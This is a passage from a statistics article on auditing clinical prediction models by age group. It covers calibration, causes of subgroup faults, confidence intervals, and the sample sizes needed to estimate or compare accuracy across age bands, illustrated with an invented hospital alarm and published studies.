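*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports both AUROC and AUPRC for a model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours in an American intensive care unit. The AUROC was 0.89 for all test patients and 0.86 for those over 75, and the AUPRC was 0.61 and 0.59. If a larger share of the over-75s died, as is usual in intensive care, random guessing would also have had a higher AUPRC for them, so the small drop in AUPRC understates the loss. Including the over-75s in "all test patients" shrinks the gap further. Among Black patients the AUPRC was 0.45, but 9% of them died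 compared with 13% overall, so part of that shortfall would appear with any model.

### Calibration within each age band

Calibration is a more direct test for a fault because it compares the predicted risks with how often the outcome occurred. In both age groups of the four-level example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate, even though sensitivity differs by 30 points between the groups.

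van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when to expect this. A ward alarm makes a prognosis: it uses a patient's present condition to predict a later event. If older patients are more often in poor condition, but the same condition carries the same risk at every age, a calibrated model stays calibrated in each band while its AUROC changes. Diagnosis tends to work the other way round, because the disease produces the findings. If a disease is commoner in old age but looks the same, sensitivity and specificity stay put and calibration shifts.

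To test this, van Amsterdam examined 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the change in AUROC between the original study and the validation was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. Only 16 of the validations involved diagnostic models. The data did not include calibration, so that half of the theory remains untested.

The chest X-ray model described earlier had far lower sensitivity at ages 18 to 44 than at 65 to 74. Airflow obstruction is rarer in the young, but according to the theory, rarity alone should not lower a diagnostic model's sensitivity. Obstruction may leave fewer signs on younger people's X-rays, or the model may infer age from the image and lower its estimate for younger patients.

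For the invented hospital, the first step would be to add up the predicted risks of the 250 patients aged 80 and over. If the total were 30, the O/E ratio would be 40/30, or 1.33, so the model would be underestimating risk in the oldest band, which could explain the missed patients. If the total were 40, the average predicted risk would be right, and the missed patients would need another explanation.

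QRISK3 overestimates cardiovascular risk in older people because of a fault in the model. Its statistical method treats people who die of something else, such as cancer, as if they had left the study with their cardiovascular risk unchanged. Many older people die of other causes first, so the model predicts more cardiovascular disease than occurs. CRISK-CCI, which treats those deaths as a competing outcome, had excellent calibration in older women. Livingstone and colleagues found that changing the model affected the overestimation but had little effect on the low C-statistic in the oldest age group. The overestimation also affects treatment, because English guidelines recommend offering statins when the ten-year risk reaches 10%.

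A model can also be well calibrated despite a low C-statistic. *Stroke risk in older British men* tested four tools on men aged 60 to 79. All had C-statistics between 0.63 and 0.66, but QRISK3 was reasonably well calibrated for stroke.

A calibrated model can still be useless. The age-only model is perfectly calibrated in every band, but it gives all patients in a band the same risk. The O/E ratio can also equal 1 because errors cancel, with predicted risks too high for healthier patients and too low for sicker ones. The low predictions would cause missed alarms. A calibration curve, which compares predicted and observed risk at each level of risk, would show these errors, but it needs many more events to estimate.

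Calibration also does not measure how much benefit the model provides. In the four-level example, a threshold of 10% implies that staff would accept nine false alarms to catch one deterioration. The net benefit per 1,000 patients is then 15 − 45/9 = 10 for the younger group and 80 − 200/9 ≈ 58 for the older group. The model therefore provides more benefit to the older patients, despite its lower specificity in that group.

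In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) object to comparing these figures directly, because they ignore how much illness each group already had. Their measure takes the share of each group without the outcome (97% and 90% here) and adds the net benefit, scaled by how well the treatment works. With the alarm, the older group would still be worse off than the younger group, but the gap would be smaller than without it.

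### Causes of real faults

A model may have learned from too few patients of a given age. Most of the scores that Covino and colleagues tested on the over-80s came from populations with median ages between 50 and 72. Adding age as an input may not be enough to correct this. Pfohl and colleagues used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Their predictions for a small, mixed ethnic group remained miscalibrated when the model included each person's ethnicity, and improved only when the researchers fitted a separate model for each group. They suggest that the group's small size may be the reason.

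Illness may also present differently with age. Covino and colleagues note that older bodies often respond less strongly to severe illness, so an 88-year-old with a serious infection may have nearly normal vital signs and a low score. When they compared patients aged 80 to 86 with those aged 87 and over, every component of the scores except oxygen saturation contributed differently to the prediction, so the same reading can mean different things even among the over-80s.

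Frailty may matter more than age. *Impact of frailty on the performance of the National Early Warning Score*, a study of patients in hospital with covid-19, found that a version of NEWS identified 61% of the frail patients who died and 86% of the non-frail patients who died. The intervals are wide (36% to 83% and 64% to 97%).

Other evidence points against a difference by age. *Predicting severe outcomes using national early warning score (NEWS)* found an AUROC for death in hospital of 0.666 in patients under 80 and 0.648 in those 80 or older, a difference that chance could easily explain. But a rapid response system, which sends a specialist team to deteriorating patients, had already identified all of these patients. They were all visibly ill, and this narrow case mix may have lowered AUROC in both groups and hidden a difference.

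Test results may be missing or misleading for one age group. Livingstone and colleagues had no cholesterol measurement for 85% of their patients and estimated the values statistically. If doctors measure cholesterol less often at some ages, the model relies on estimates more often at those ages. Roller and colleagues also tested a model of kidney transplant failure, which had an AUPRC of 0.72 for younger patients and 0.51 for older ones. They suspect the gap is due to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function that is less reliable in frail people with little muscle.

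Finally, the recorded outcomes may be wrong. Brain and colleagues point out that doctors often miss dementia, especially early on, so a correct model can appear to overestimate risk. Roller and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the urgency labels at a German emergency department were wrong. Staff are also known to rate children as more urgent than they are, so labelling errors may explain part of any gap between age groups there.

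The hospital's alarm can have the same problem. If it counts only death or a move to intensive care as deterioration, an 88-year-old who becomes gravely ill, stays on the ward because doctors judge intensive care unsuitable, and survives will count as a non-event. A model trained on many such records will predict lower risks for very old patients. It will also look well calibrated when the hospital tests it on records that miss the same deteriorations, so comparing predictions with recorded outcomes will not reveal the fault.

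### Choosing age bands

Performance gaps also depend on where researchers set the boundaries between age groups. A cut at 80 separates a 79-year-old from an 80-year-old but groups the 80-year-old with a 97-year-old. Covino and colleagues avoided this by calculating AUROC in overlapping five-year windows, each starting a year later than the last. They found that the one score that improved with age outperformed the other four only after age 94, which a single band for the over-80s would have hidden.

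Splitting age into two categories can also affect whether developers include it in a model. According to the review *One Score Fits All?*, the developers of NEWS left age out because it hardly improved AUROC. But they had tested age only as under or over 65, and they did not consider calibration, which can be poor in an age group without much effect on AUROC.

Wide bands raise AUROC because age varies more within them than within narrow ones. The hospital's youngest band covers 32 years and its 65 to 79 band covers 15, so a gap in AUROC between them would partly reflect their widths. Bands of equal width make the comparison fairer, but they may not match changes in treatment, and bands that do are more useful to clinicians. Researchers can also avoid boundaries by modeling age as a continuous variable.

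Children's normal heart and breathing rates are higher than adults' and change as they grow, so a model trained on adults could mistake a healthy toddler for a deteriorating patient. For an alarm intended for adults, like the hospital's, this is a limit of its intended use, and the hospital should not use it on the children's ward. If the developer includes children in the intended use, poor accuracy among them is a fault of the model. The emergency model that Roller and colleagues tested covered children, and its sensitivity for the most urgent category was 0.78 in under-18s and 0.86 overall.

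## How many patients an age group needs for a reliable estimate

The invented hospital's sensitivity of 75% at age 80 and over is based on only 40 events. A confidence interval shows how uncertain that estimate is, and researchers can rearrange its formula to calculate how many patients an age group needs.

### The interval around a sensitivity

Sensitivity is a proportion. If a band has n events and the model flags a share p of them, the simplest 95% confidence interval is

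p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much p typically varies from one sample of n events to the next. For 30 of 40 events, it is √(0.75 × 0.25/40), or 0.068, so the interval runs from 62% to 88%.

This simple interval takes the standard error from the observed sensitivity, which may itself be wrong. The Wilson interval instead tries out every possible true sensitivity, works out the standard error for each, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result. With z = 1.96, its limits are

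(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The table applies this formula to each of the hospital's age bands.

| Age | Events flagged | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
| 50–64 | 102 of 120 | 85% | 78% to 90% |
| 65–79 | 174 of 200 | 87% | 82% to 91% |
| 80 and over | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| All ages | 340 of 400 | 85% | 81% to 88% |

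The hospital can be fairly confident about the model's performance in patients aged 65 to 79. For those aged 80 and over, its data are consistent both with the model missing four in ten deteriorating patients and with it working as well as it does for everyone else, a difference that would matter greatly to a safety committee.

To plan a study, researchers choose the margin d that they can accept on either side of the estimate and solve the simple formula for n:

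n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

At a sensitivity of 75%, a margin of ten percentage points requires about 72 events and a margin of five requires about 288. Halving the margin quadruples the number of events needed. A planner who doesn't know the sensitivity can assume 50%, which requires the most events, about 384 for a margin of five points.

### Events, non-events and the number of patients

The n in these formulas is the number of events, so the number of patients needed depends on how often the outcome occurs. At a sensitivity of 85%, a margin of error of five percentage points requires 196 events in any age band. At the hospital, 16% of patients aged 80 and over deteriorate, so it would need about 1,225 of them to get 196 events. Only 2% of patients aged 18 to 49 deteriorate, so it would need 9,800 patients in that band.

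For specificity, n is instead the number of non-events. If the model's specificity were 90% in both bands, the margin would be 1.3 points for the youngest patients, who have 1,960 non-events, and 4.1 points for the oldest, who have 210. For positive predictive value, n is the number of patients the model flags.

A report by age band should therefore give the numbers of events and non-events as well as the number of patients.

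### The rule of 100 events and 100 non-events

A common rule of thumb is that a validation study needs at least 100 events and 100 non-events. Statisticians derived it by simulating validation studies of different sizes, or by drawing repeated samples from large datasets, and checking when the results became stable. They suggested 200 of each for drawing a calibration curve.

The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with E events and N non-events, the squared standard error is

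[A(1 − A) + (E − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (N − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (E × N)

For an age group with 100 events and 100 non-events, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.031 and a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.06. With 20 events and 100 non-events, the interval widens to about ±0.12, or 0.68 to 0.92.

For a fixed number of events, adding non-events soon does little to narrow the confidence interval. At an AUROC of 0.80, the interval would be ±0.09 for the hospital's oldest band, which has 40 events and 210 non-events, and ±0.08 for the youngest, which has 40 events and 1,960 non-events. Even unlimited non-events would not bring it below ±0.08.

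Whether a margin of ±0.06 is narrow enough depends on how small a gap the study needs to detect. The AUROC of eCARTv5, the commercial ward alarm, differed by only 0.04 between its best and worst age bands, so 100 events in each band would not estimate either AUROC precisely enough to show such a difference. Sensitivity estimates based on 100 events are also imprecise, with a margin of ±7 percentage points at a true value of 85%.

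Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept the rule as a starting point but object that it does not account for the model or the setting. Precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks vary between patients, which cannot be determined from the number of events.

### Four calculations for a validation study

Riley and colleagues replace the rule with four calculations, one each for the O/E ratio, the calibration slope, AUROC and net benefit. For each measure, researchers choose how narrow the confidence interval should be and calculate how many patients that takes. The largest of the four numbers is the minimum sample size. The calculations need the expected event frequency, AUROC and distribution of predicted risks, which usually come from the study that developed the model. Researchers can assume at first that the model is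 well calibrated.

Their example is ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted with covid-19. They expected 43% of patients to deteriorate and the model to have an AUROC of 0.77.

| Measure | Target width of the interval | Patients needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
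| Net benefit, threshold 10% | 0.2 | 38 | 16 |
| Net benefit, threshold 30% | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients, about four times the 233 that would supply 100 events. Riley and colleagues calculated this number for a whole study. A hospital that wants the same precision for patients aged 80 and over has to repeat the calculation with that group's event frequency and spread of risks, and then find the resulting number of patients in that group.

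**The O/E ratio.** For a well-calibrated model, the standard error of the natural logarithm of O/E is approximately √((1 − f)/O), where f is the event frequency and O is the number of observed events. A 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 1.1 requires a standard error of 0.051. If 10% of an age group have the outcome, the group needs 0.9/0.051², or 346 events, which means 3,460 patients.

The hospital's oldest band, where the outcome is more frequent, would need 323 events among about 2,020 patients. The youngest would need a similar number of events, 377, but among nearly 19,000 patients, about nine times as many.

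With 40 events at age 80 and over, the hospital can detect only gross miscalibration in that band. Suppose again that the predicted risks there add up to 30, so that O/E is 1.33. The interval runs from 1.00 to 1.77, so the model might be almost right on average or might predict little more than half the true number of events.

The calibration slope shows whether a model's predictions are too extreme, whereas O/E shows whether they are too high or too low overall. Researchers estimate the slope by fitting a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the log odds of the predicted risks. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low, which is common when developers fitted the model too closely to their own data.

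The slope required the most patients of the four measures for ISARIC 4C. It is hard to estimate when patients have similar predicted risks, just as the slope of a line is hard to judge from points bunched together. When Riley and colleagues assumed that the patients in the new study were more alike, the number needed rose above 949.

Patients of similar age tend to have similar risks, so a hundred events among the over-80s will usually give a less precise estimate of the calibration slope than a hundred events among adults of all ages.

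**AUROC.** Riley and colleagues use a formula by Newcombe that is closely related to the one above. Estimating the AUROC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide (±0.05) took fewer patients than estimating O/E or the slope did.

Riley and colleagues divide net benefit by the event frequency, so that a perfect model scores 1. The precision of the estimate depends heavily on the threshold. At a 10% threshold, false alarms count for little and the model misses few events, so 38 patients were enough, compared with 407 at 30%. A study sized only for net benefit at a low threshold would be far too small to check calibration.

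The next table applies the formulas to the hospital's patients aged 80 and over. The last column assumes that the hospital keeps recruiting patients of all ages in the same proportions as now.

| Goal for the band aged 80 and over | Events | Patients aged 80 and over | Patients of all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital has now | 40 | 250 | 5,850 |
| Rule of thumb, 100 events | 100 | 625 | 14,600 |
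| AUROC of 0.80, ±0.05 | 117 | 730 | 17,000 |
| Sensitivity of 75%, ±5 points | 288 | 1,800 | 42,000 |
| O/E ratio of 1, from 0.9 to 1.1 | 323 | 2,020 | 47,000 |

The calibration slope is missing because the number of patients it requires depends on the spread of the predicted risks, but that number would probably be the largest. A hospital could report a respectable AUROC for its oldest patients with far fewer of them than it would need to tell whether their predicted risks were accurate.

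Even a very large dataset can have too few patients in a subgroup defined by age and another characteristic. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models' predictions for 50,650 intensive care patients. Only 581 of them were aged 80 or over and had a cardiac diagnosis, which Adu Bonsu judged too few for the analysis.

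### How the target widths affect the answer

No formula determines how narrow a confidence interval should be. Riley and colleagues found that cutting the target width of the interval for the calibration slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the required sample size for ISARIC 4C from 949 patients to 2,137.

To choose a sample size, they recommend simulating 100 or more validation studies of the proposed size, with the model's predictions set to be correct, and drawing all the calibration curves on one graph. With 949 patients, the curves differed by about 0.05 to 0.15 at most levels of risk. With 2,137 patients, they differed by 0.05 to 0.10, an improvement that hardly seems to justify the extra recruitment. With 100 events, they differed by 0.20 to 0.25.

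The same exercise with 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the event, shows how much calibration curves can vary in a group the size of the hospital's oldest band. Among patients whose predicted risk was below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from 0 to about 30%. The model was perfectly calibrated, but any one of these studies could have made it look badly wrong.

Hospitals often have a fixed set of records and can't recruit more patients. Before starting the analysis, they can run the sample size calculations in reverse, entering the number of patients in each age band to find how wide the confidence intervals will be.

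### What simulations show about 100 and 200 events

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) tested the rule of thumb in *External validation of clinical prediction models*. They simulated models with correct predictions, varying how often the outcome occurred, how widely the predicted risks were spread, and the expected number of events, which ranged from 50 to 800. For each combination, they generated 500 validation studies and averaged the widths of the confidence intervals.

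The rule worked acceptably for AUROC but poorly for calibration. When predicted risks varied very little between patients, the interval for the calibration slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events, so a perfectly calibrated model could appear to have a slope of 0.5 or 1.5. When the outcome was rare and the risks varied widely, the interval was about 0.4 wide with 100 events.

Snell and colleagues then used a real model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. About 22% of the patients in its development study had such a clot. The table gives the average width of the intervals in 1,000 simulated studies, and the number of events needed to reach a width they considered precise.

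| Measure | Width with 100 events | Width with 200 events | Events for target width |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.09 | 0.06 | 85 (width 0.1) |
| O/E ratio | 0.35 | 0.25 | 302 (width 0.2, on the log scale) |
| Calibration slope | 0.46 | 0.33 | 531 (width 0.2) |

The validation study would need 2,430 patients to reach the 531 events. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of events, so with 40 events the interval for this model's slope would be about 0.7 wide.

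In a population where 13% of patients had a clot and the risks were spread differently, the required sample size was 3,156 patients with 400 events. In the original population, where 22% had a clot, it fell from 2,430 patients to 1,900 when Snell and colleagues assumed that the model was miscalibrated, with a true calibration slope of 0.8. Assuming perfect calibration is therefore the more cautious choice when planning a study.

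These widths are also averages, so some studies will have wider intervals. Snell and colleagues mention a stricter approach, requiring the target width in 95% of simulated studies, but it takes even more patients.

### Intervals for very small groups

The simple interval for a proportion is unreliable when a group is small or the result is close to 0% or 100%. If the model had flagged all 40 patients in the oldest group who deteriorated, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that the estimate has no uncertainty. The Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%.

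If a model's true sensitivity is 95% and an age band has 40 events, the simple 95% interval contains the true value in only 87% of samples. This is mainly because the model flags all 40 events in 13% of samples, which gives an interval of zero width at 100%. The Wilson interval contains the true value in 95% of samples.

Adu Bonsu simulated the same type of interval for his own index, which combines the disagreement between two models with the death rate in a group. The intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients, 92.9% with 25, and close to the intended 95% with about 100. Unlike sensitivity, his index is not a plain proportion, so these figures are only a rough guide.

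Confidence intervals for AUROC are usually calculated with DeLong's method, which estimates the standard error from how each patient ranks against those with the opposite outcome. If every event has a higher predicted risk than every non-event, these rankings don't vary, so the interval has no width. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox for analysing models by subgroup, therefore switches to Newcombe's method when a group has 50 patients or fewer, or when its AUROC is exactly 1. It uses Wilson intervals for sensitivity and specificity.

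Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox also offers the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing patients, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies between them. In a small group, some of these samples may contain no events, which leaves AUROC undefined, so they draw events and non-events separately. The bootstrap still can't measure the uncertainty in a perfect score, because if the model flagged four events out of four, every new sample will also show four out of four.

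A better interval shows the uncertainty in a small group's estimate more accurately, but it adds no information about the group. Sutariya and Petersen let users set a minimum group size, and the software skips any smaller group. Partial pooling can narrow the interval by using data from other age bands, but it assumes that the bands have something in common.

### Repeated records from the same patient

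All these formulas assume that observations are independent, as they are when each patient is counted once. A ward alarm scores the same patient repeatedly, so its scores are not independent. If the model underestimates an 88-year-old's risk at two o'clock, it will probably do so again at three.

Statisticians account for the correlation between records from the same patient with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of records per patient and r is that correlation. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

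Suppose each of the 40 oldest patients who deteriorated had 24 hourly scores beforehand, 960 in all, and 75% of the scores were above the threshold. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. But if the correlation between scores from the same patient is 0.5, the design effect is 12.5, so the 960 scores are equivalent to about 77 independent ones and the margin is 9.7 points. At a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to about 49. Recording scores more often can't make up for having few patients, because at a correlation of 0.5 even unlimited scores from 40 patients are equivalent to no more than 80 independent ones.

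The chest X-ray model's wide interval at ages 18 to 44, from 0.15 to 0.46, may be an example of this effect. If its 55 examinations had each come from a different patient, a Wilson interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.43. The published interval is about as wide as one from 34 separate patients. The test data held more than twice as many examinations with obstruction as patients, so some patients must have had several.

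Analysts can also handle repeated records by bootstrapping whole patients, so that all of a patient's records enter or leave the sample together, or by counting each patient once. Either way, a table of results by age should give the number of patients with events next to the number of records.

### Building a model that is precise for each group

Developers also need to know how many patients it takes to build a model whose predictions are precise in every age group. Existing guidance concentrates on the population as a whole. Following it prevents overfitting and makes the average prediction accurate, but individual predictions can remain very uncertain.

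*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Whittle, Riley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that predicts how much air a child can breathe out in one second from age, height and sex. The data came from 654 people aged 3 to 19 in East Boston, who breathed out 2.64 litres on average. Existing guidance gives a minimum of 237 participants. At that size, the confidence interval around a prediction would be 0.21 litres wide on average, but as much as 0.51 litres wide for some children.

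They wanted no interval wider than 0.3 litres. For a child whose predictor values form the row x, the number of participants needed is

n = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / (width/3.92)²

Here I is the unit information matrix, which measures how much information an average participant provides about the effects of age, height and sex. The constant 3.92 is twice 1.96. The numerator is larger for children with unusual combinations of characteristics, because the data contain fewer children like them. Whittle and colleagues calculated n for every child in the dataset and used the largest value, 694.

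That is nearly three times the usual minimum, and it is the total for the whole study, not for each group. The children with the least precise predictions determine this total. The existing 654 records fall just short, with a widest interval of 0.309 litres.

Whittle and colleagues found almost the same precision for girls and boys, with average interval widths of 0.122 and 0.125 litres. They did not compare age groups, although the same calculation would allow it. More data would barely narrow an interval meant to contain a child's actual result, because individual children vary around their predictions. That interval would be about 1.63 litres wide with 654 participants and still 1.63 with 100 million.

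Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, the companion paper on outcomes that occur over time, consider a model for the return of breast cancer within five years. The usual minimum was 355 patients, but keeping the interval narrower than 20 percentage points for every woman with a true risk of 30% or less required about 920. Precision matters most for these women because a decision about chemotherapy might depend on a risk threshold of 20%. The average chance that the model would put such a woman on the wrong side of that threshold was 18% with 355 patients and 12% with 920.

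Both calculations apply only to regression models. For other kinds, such as random forests, *A general sample size framework* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) simulates the whole model-building process thousands of times. Developers first list any characteristics on which they want to check fairness, even if the model will not use them. They can then choose a sample size that gives, for instance, a 90% chance of a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

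The formula-based approach can mislead for age groups because it assumes the model has the right form. If the developers of a ward alarm assume that a fast pulse means the same at 40 and at 85, data from thousands of younger patients will make the prediction for an 85-year-old look precise. If a fast pulse means something different in old age, that prediction will be precise but wrong. Letting the effect vary with age corrects this, but predictions for very old patients then depend mostly on data from that group, so more very old patients are needed.

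### Age tables published in 2026

Recent papers often include a table of accuracy by age, as TRIPOD+AI recommends for key subgroups, but the age groups can contain very few events. In *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) predict which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab, so the non-responders are the events. The table gives the model's results for 97 patients held out of training, with Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

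| Age | Patients | Events | Events flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0% (0% to 66%) | 1.000 |
| 16–40 | 71 | 19 | 10 | 53% (32% to 73%) | 0.854 |
| 40 and over | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% (51% to 100%) | Undefined |

The top row has the worst possible sensitivity (0%) and the best possible AUROC (1). Both non-responders under 16 had higher predicted risks than all 20 responders, but neither reached the threshold. With only two events, a different prediction for one non-responder could raise the sensitivity to 50% or lower the AUROC to 0.5.

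The model correctly flagged all four patients in the oldest group as non-responders, giving a sensitivity of 100%. A rule that flagged everybody would have done as well, and specificity and AUROC cannot be calculated because the group has no responders. The lower limit of the exact binomial confidence interval for sensitivity is 40%. Jiang and colleagues note the group's small size and decline to draw any conclusion about fairness.

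Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026) had even less data in *preoperative MRI features for predicting microvascular decompression outcomes in trigeminal neuralgia*. Their model uses 12 predictors to predict whether an operation will relieve a severe form of facial pain. The operation failed in only 6 of the 99 patients, or half a failure per predictor. They planned an exploratory analysis reporting accuracy separately for patients under 65 and those aged 65 and over.

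At least one of those two bands has three or fewer of the six failures. With three, the share of failures that the model identifies can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and even three out of three has a Wilson interval from 44% to 100%. No result from such a band could show that the model is robust across ages. The overall figures are also doubtful, because Chen and colleagues report that the model correctly identified 87.5% of failures, but the study had only 6. The 87.5% matches the 14 of 16 in their count of predictions.

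The numbers are larger in *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model for mortality prediction* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of intensive care patients with lung cancer. The model's AUROC was 0.782 (interval 0.685 to 0.880) in patients under 65, of whom 21 died, and 0.797 (interval 0.723 to 0.871) in those aged 65 and over, of whom 50 died. Xia and colleagues describe the performance as stable across ages. The two estimates are close, but the intervals are wide enough that the model could be mediocre in younger patients and good in older ones, or the reverse.

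The study justifies its sample size with the rule of 100 events, citing 239 deaths. Of those, 168 were in the data used to build the model. Before it was divided by age, the test set had 71 deaths, fewer than the 100 the rule requires for a single group.

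## How many patients are needed to detect a gap between age groups

The hospital's model flagged 87% of the deteriorating patients aged 65 to 79 and 75% of those aged 80 and over. To judge whether chance alone could explain the 12-point gap, the hospital needs the uncertainty of the gap itself, which is larger than the uncertainty of either group's sensitivity because chance affects both.

### The standard error of a gap

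The two age bands contain different patients, so their errors are independent and the squares of their standard errors add:

SE of gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events. The standard error of the sensitivity is 2.4 percentage points at ages 65 to 79, with 200 events, and 6.8 points at 80 and over, with 40 events. The standard error of the gap is 7.2 points, and unlimited data on patients aged 65 to 79 would lower it only to 6.8 because nearly all of the error comes from the oldest band.

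The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 12 ± 14 points (−2 to 26), so the model may miss far more of the oldest patients or slightly fewer.

A significance test assumes there is no gap, so it uses one sensitivity for both bands. The model flagged 204 of the 240 events, or 85%, which gives the gap a standard error of 6.2 points. The 12-point gap is therefore 12/6.2 = 1.94 standard errors, a ratio called z. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the true sensitivities were equal, is about 0.052. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes instead of assuming a bell curve, gives a p-value of 0.086.

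Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means a z of at least 1.96. Whether this result is significant depends on a single patient. The p-value would have been 0.02 if the model had missed one more patient in the oldest band, and 0.12 if it had missed one fewer.

### The minimum detectable gap

A study detects a gap when the estimated gap reaches 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, the estimate would fall short half the time. For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, so the minimum detectable gap is about 2.8 standard errors.

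With 200 and 40 events, the smallest gap the hospital has a good chance of detecting is 2.8 × 6.2, or about 17 points. It is nearer 19 after allowing for the larger standard error at a lower sensitivity. The model's true sensitivity in patients aged 80 and over would therefore have to be below 70%.

If the true sensitivities were 85% and 75%, the hospital's study would find a significant gap only about one time in three. When a small study finds a significant gap, its estimate is usually too large. The hospital's estimate would have to be at least 12 points to count as significant, so if the true gap were 5 points, any significant estimate in the same direction would be more than twice the true gap.

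The same data can detect a much smaller gap in specificity, because non-events are plentiful. If specificity is around 90%, the 1,400 non-events at ages 65 to 79 and the 210 at 80 and over are enough to detect a gap of about 6 points with 80% power.

Very large gaps can be detected even in small groups. The chest X-ray model's low sensitivity at ages 18 to 44 is very unlikely to be due to chance, although that age group had only 55 examinations with obstruction.

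### Events needed for a given gap

Rearranging the formula gives the number of events needed in each band, if both have the same number:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies it to the hospital, where 16% of patients aged 80 and over deteriorate and 2% of those aged 18 to 49.

| True sensitivities | Events in each band | Patients aged 80 and over | Patients aged 18–49 |
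|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 65% | 70 | 440 | 3,500 |
| 85% and 75% | 250 | 1,560 | 12,500 |
| 85% and 80% | 900 | 5,600 | 45,000 |
| 85% and 82% | 2,400 | 15,000 | 120,000 |

Comparing the youngest and oldest bands requires both numbers in a row. To detect a 10-point gap between these bands, the hospital would need about 14,000 patients from the two bands alone.

Having equal numbers of events in each age group rarely minimises the total number of patients needed. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for groups of unequal size and shows how to divide a fixed total between them. The best division is in proportion to how variable the measure is per patient, and for sensitivity this variability rises as the outcome becomes rarer. For the comparison of the youngest and oldest groups, this gives about 7,150 patients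 aged 18 to 49 and 3,050 aged 80 and over. The total of 10,200 is roughly a quarter smaller than with equal numbers of events. The calculation requires rough values for the two sensitivities, which Singh and colleagues suggest taking from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study.

A hospital that simply collects more records will get five events at ages 65 to 79 for every one at 80 and over. At that ratio, it would need about 167 events in the oldest band to detect a difference between 85% and 75%. That means about 24,500 patients of all ages, four times as many as it has. It would need at least 147 events in the oldest band no matter how many younger patients it added.

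That minimum of 147 is also roughly the number needed to compare one band with a fixed value, such as a sensitivity the manufacturer has promised. Comparing two bands of equal size takes 250 in each, so the sample size that FDA's draft guidance requires depends on which comparison it refers to.

The required sample size rises again when testing whether a gap exceeds some tolerated amount. Singh and colleagues' formula subtracts the tolerated amount from the true gap. If the hospital tolerates 5 points and the true gap is 10, only 5 points remain to detect, and the requirement quadruples to nearly 1,000 events in each age band.

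Detecting a difference in AUROC also takes large groups. By Hanley and McNeil's approximation, detecting the 0.04 difference between eCARTv5's best and worst age bands would take about 620 events in each band if one patient in ten had the outcome.

### What a non-significant result means

If the hospital reported "no significant difference between age groups (p = 0.052)", that would not show that the model works equally well in both, though many readers would conclude that it does. The interval for the gap reaches 26 points, and the study would miss a true 10-point gap two times out of three.

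Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, call this misreading a persistent problem and note that small samples, rare events and small disadvantaged groups make it worse. Showing that a model's performance in two groups is close enough requires an equivalence test, with the acceptable difference fixed in advance.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) generated artificial patients for 16 diseases and compared a model's error rates across 15 characteristics. The largest gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points but was not significant for any disease. The smallest age group had about 30 events, enough to detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues conclude that such an audit cannot distinguish between no gap and a gap it has too little data to detect.

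Their general table of sample sizes is less reliable because it contradicts itself. For a study with 8,000 patients per group, it lists 73% power to detect a 5-point gap but a minimum detectable gap of 1.6 points.

### Overlapping confidence intervals

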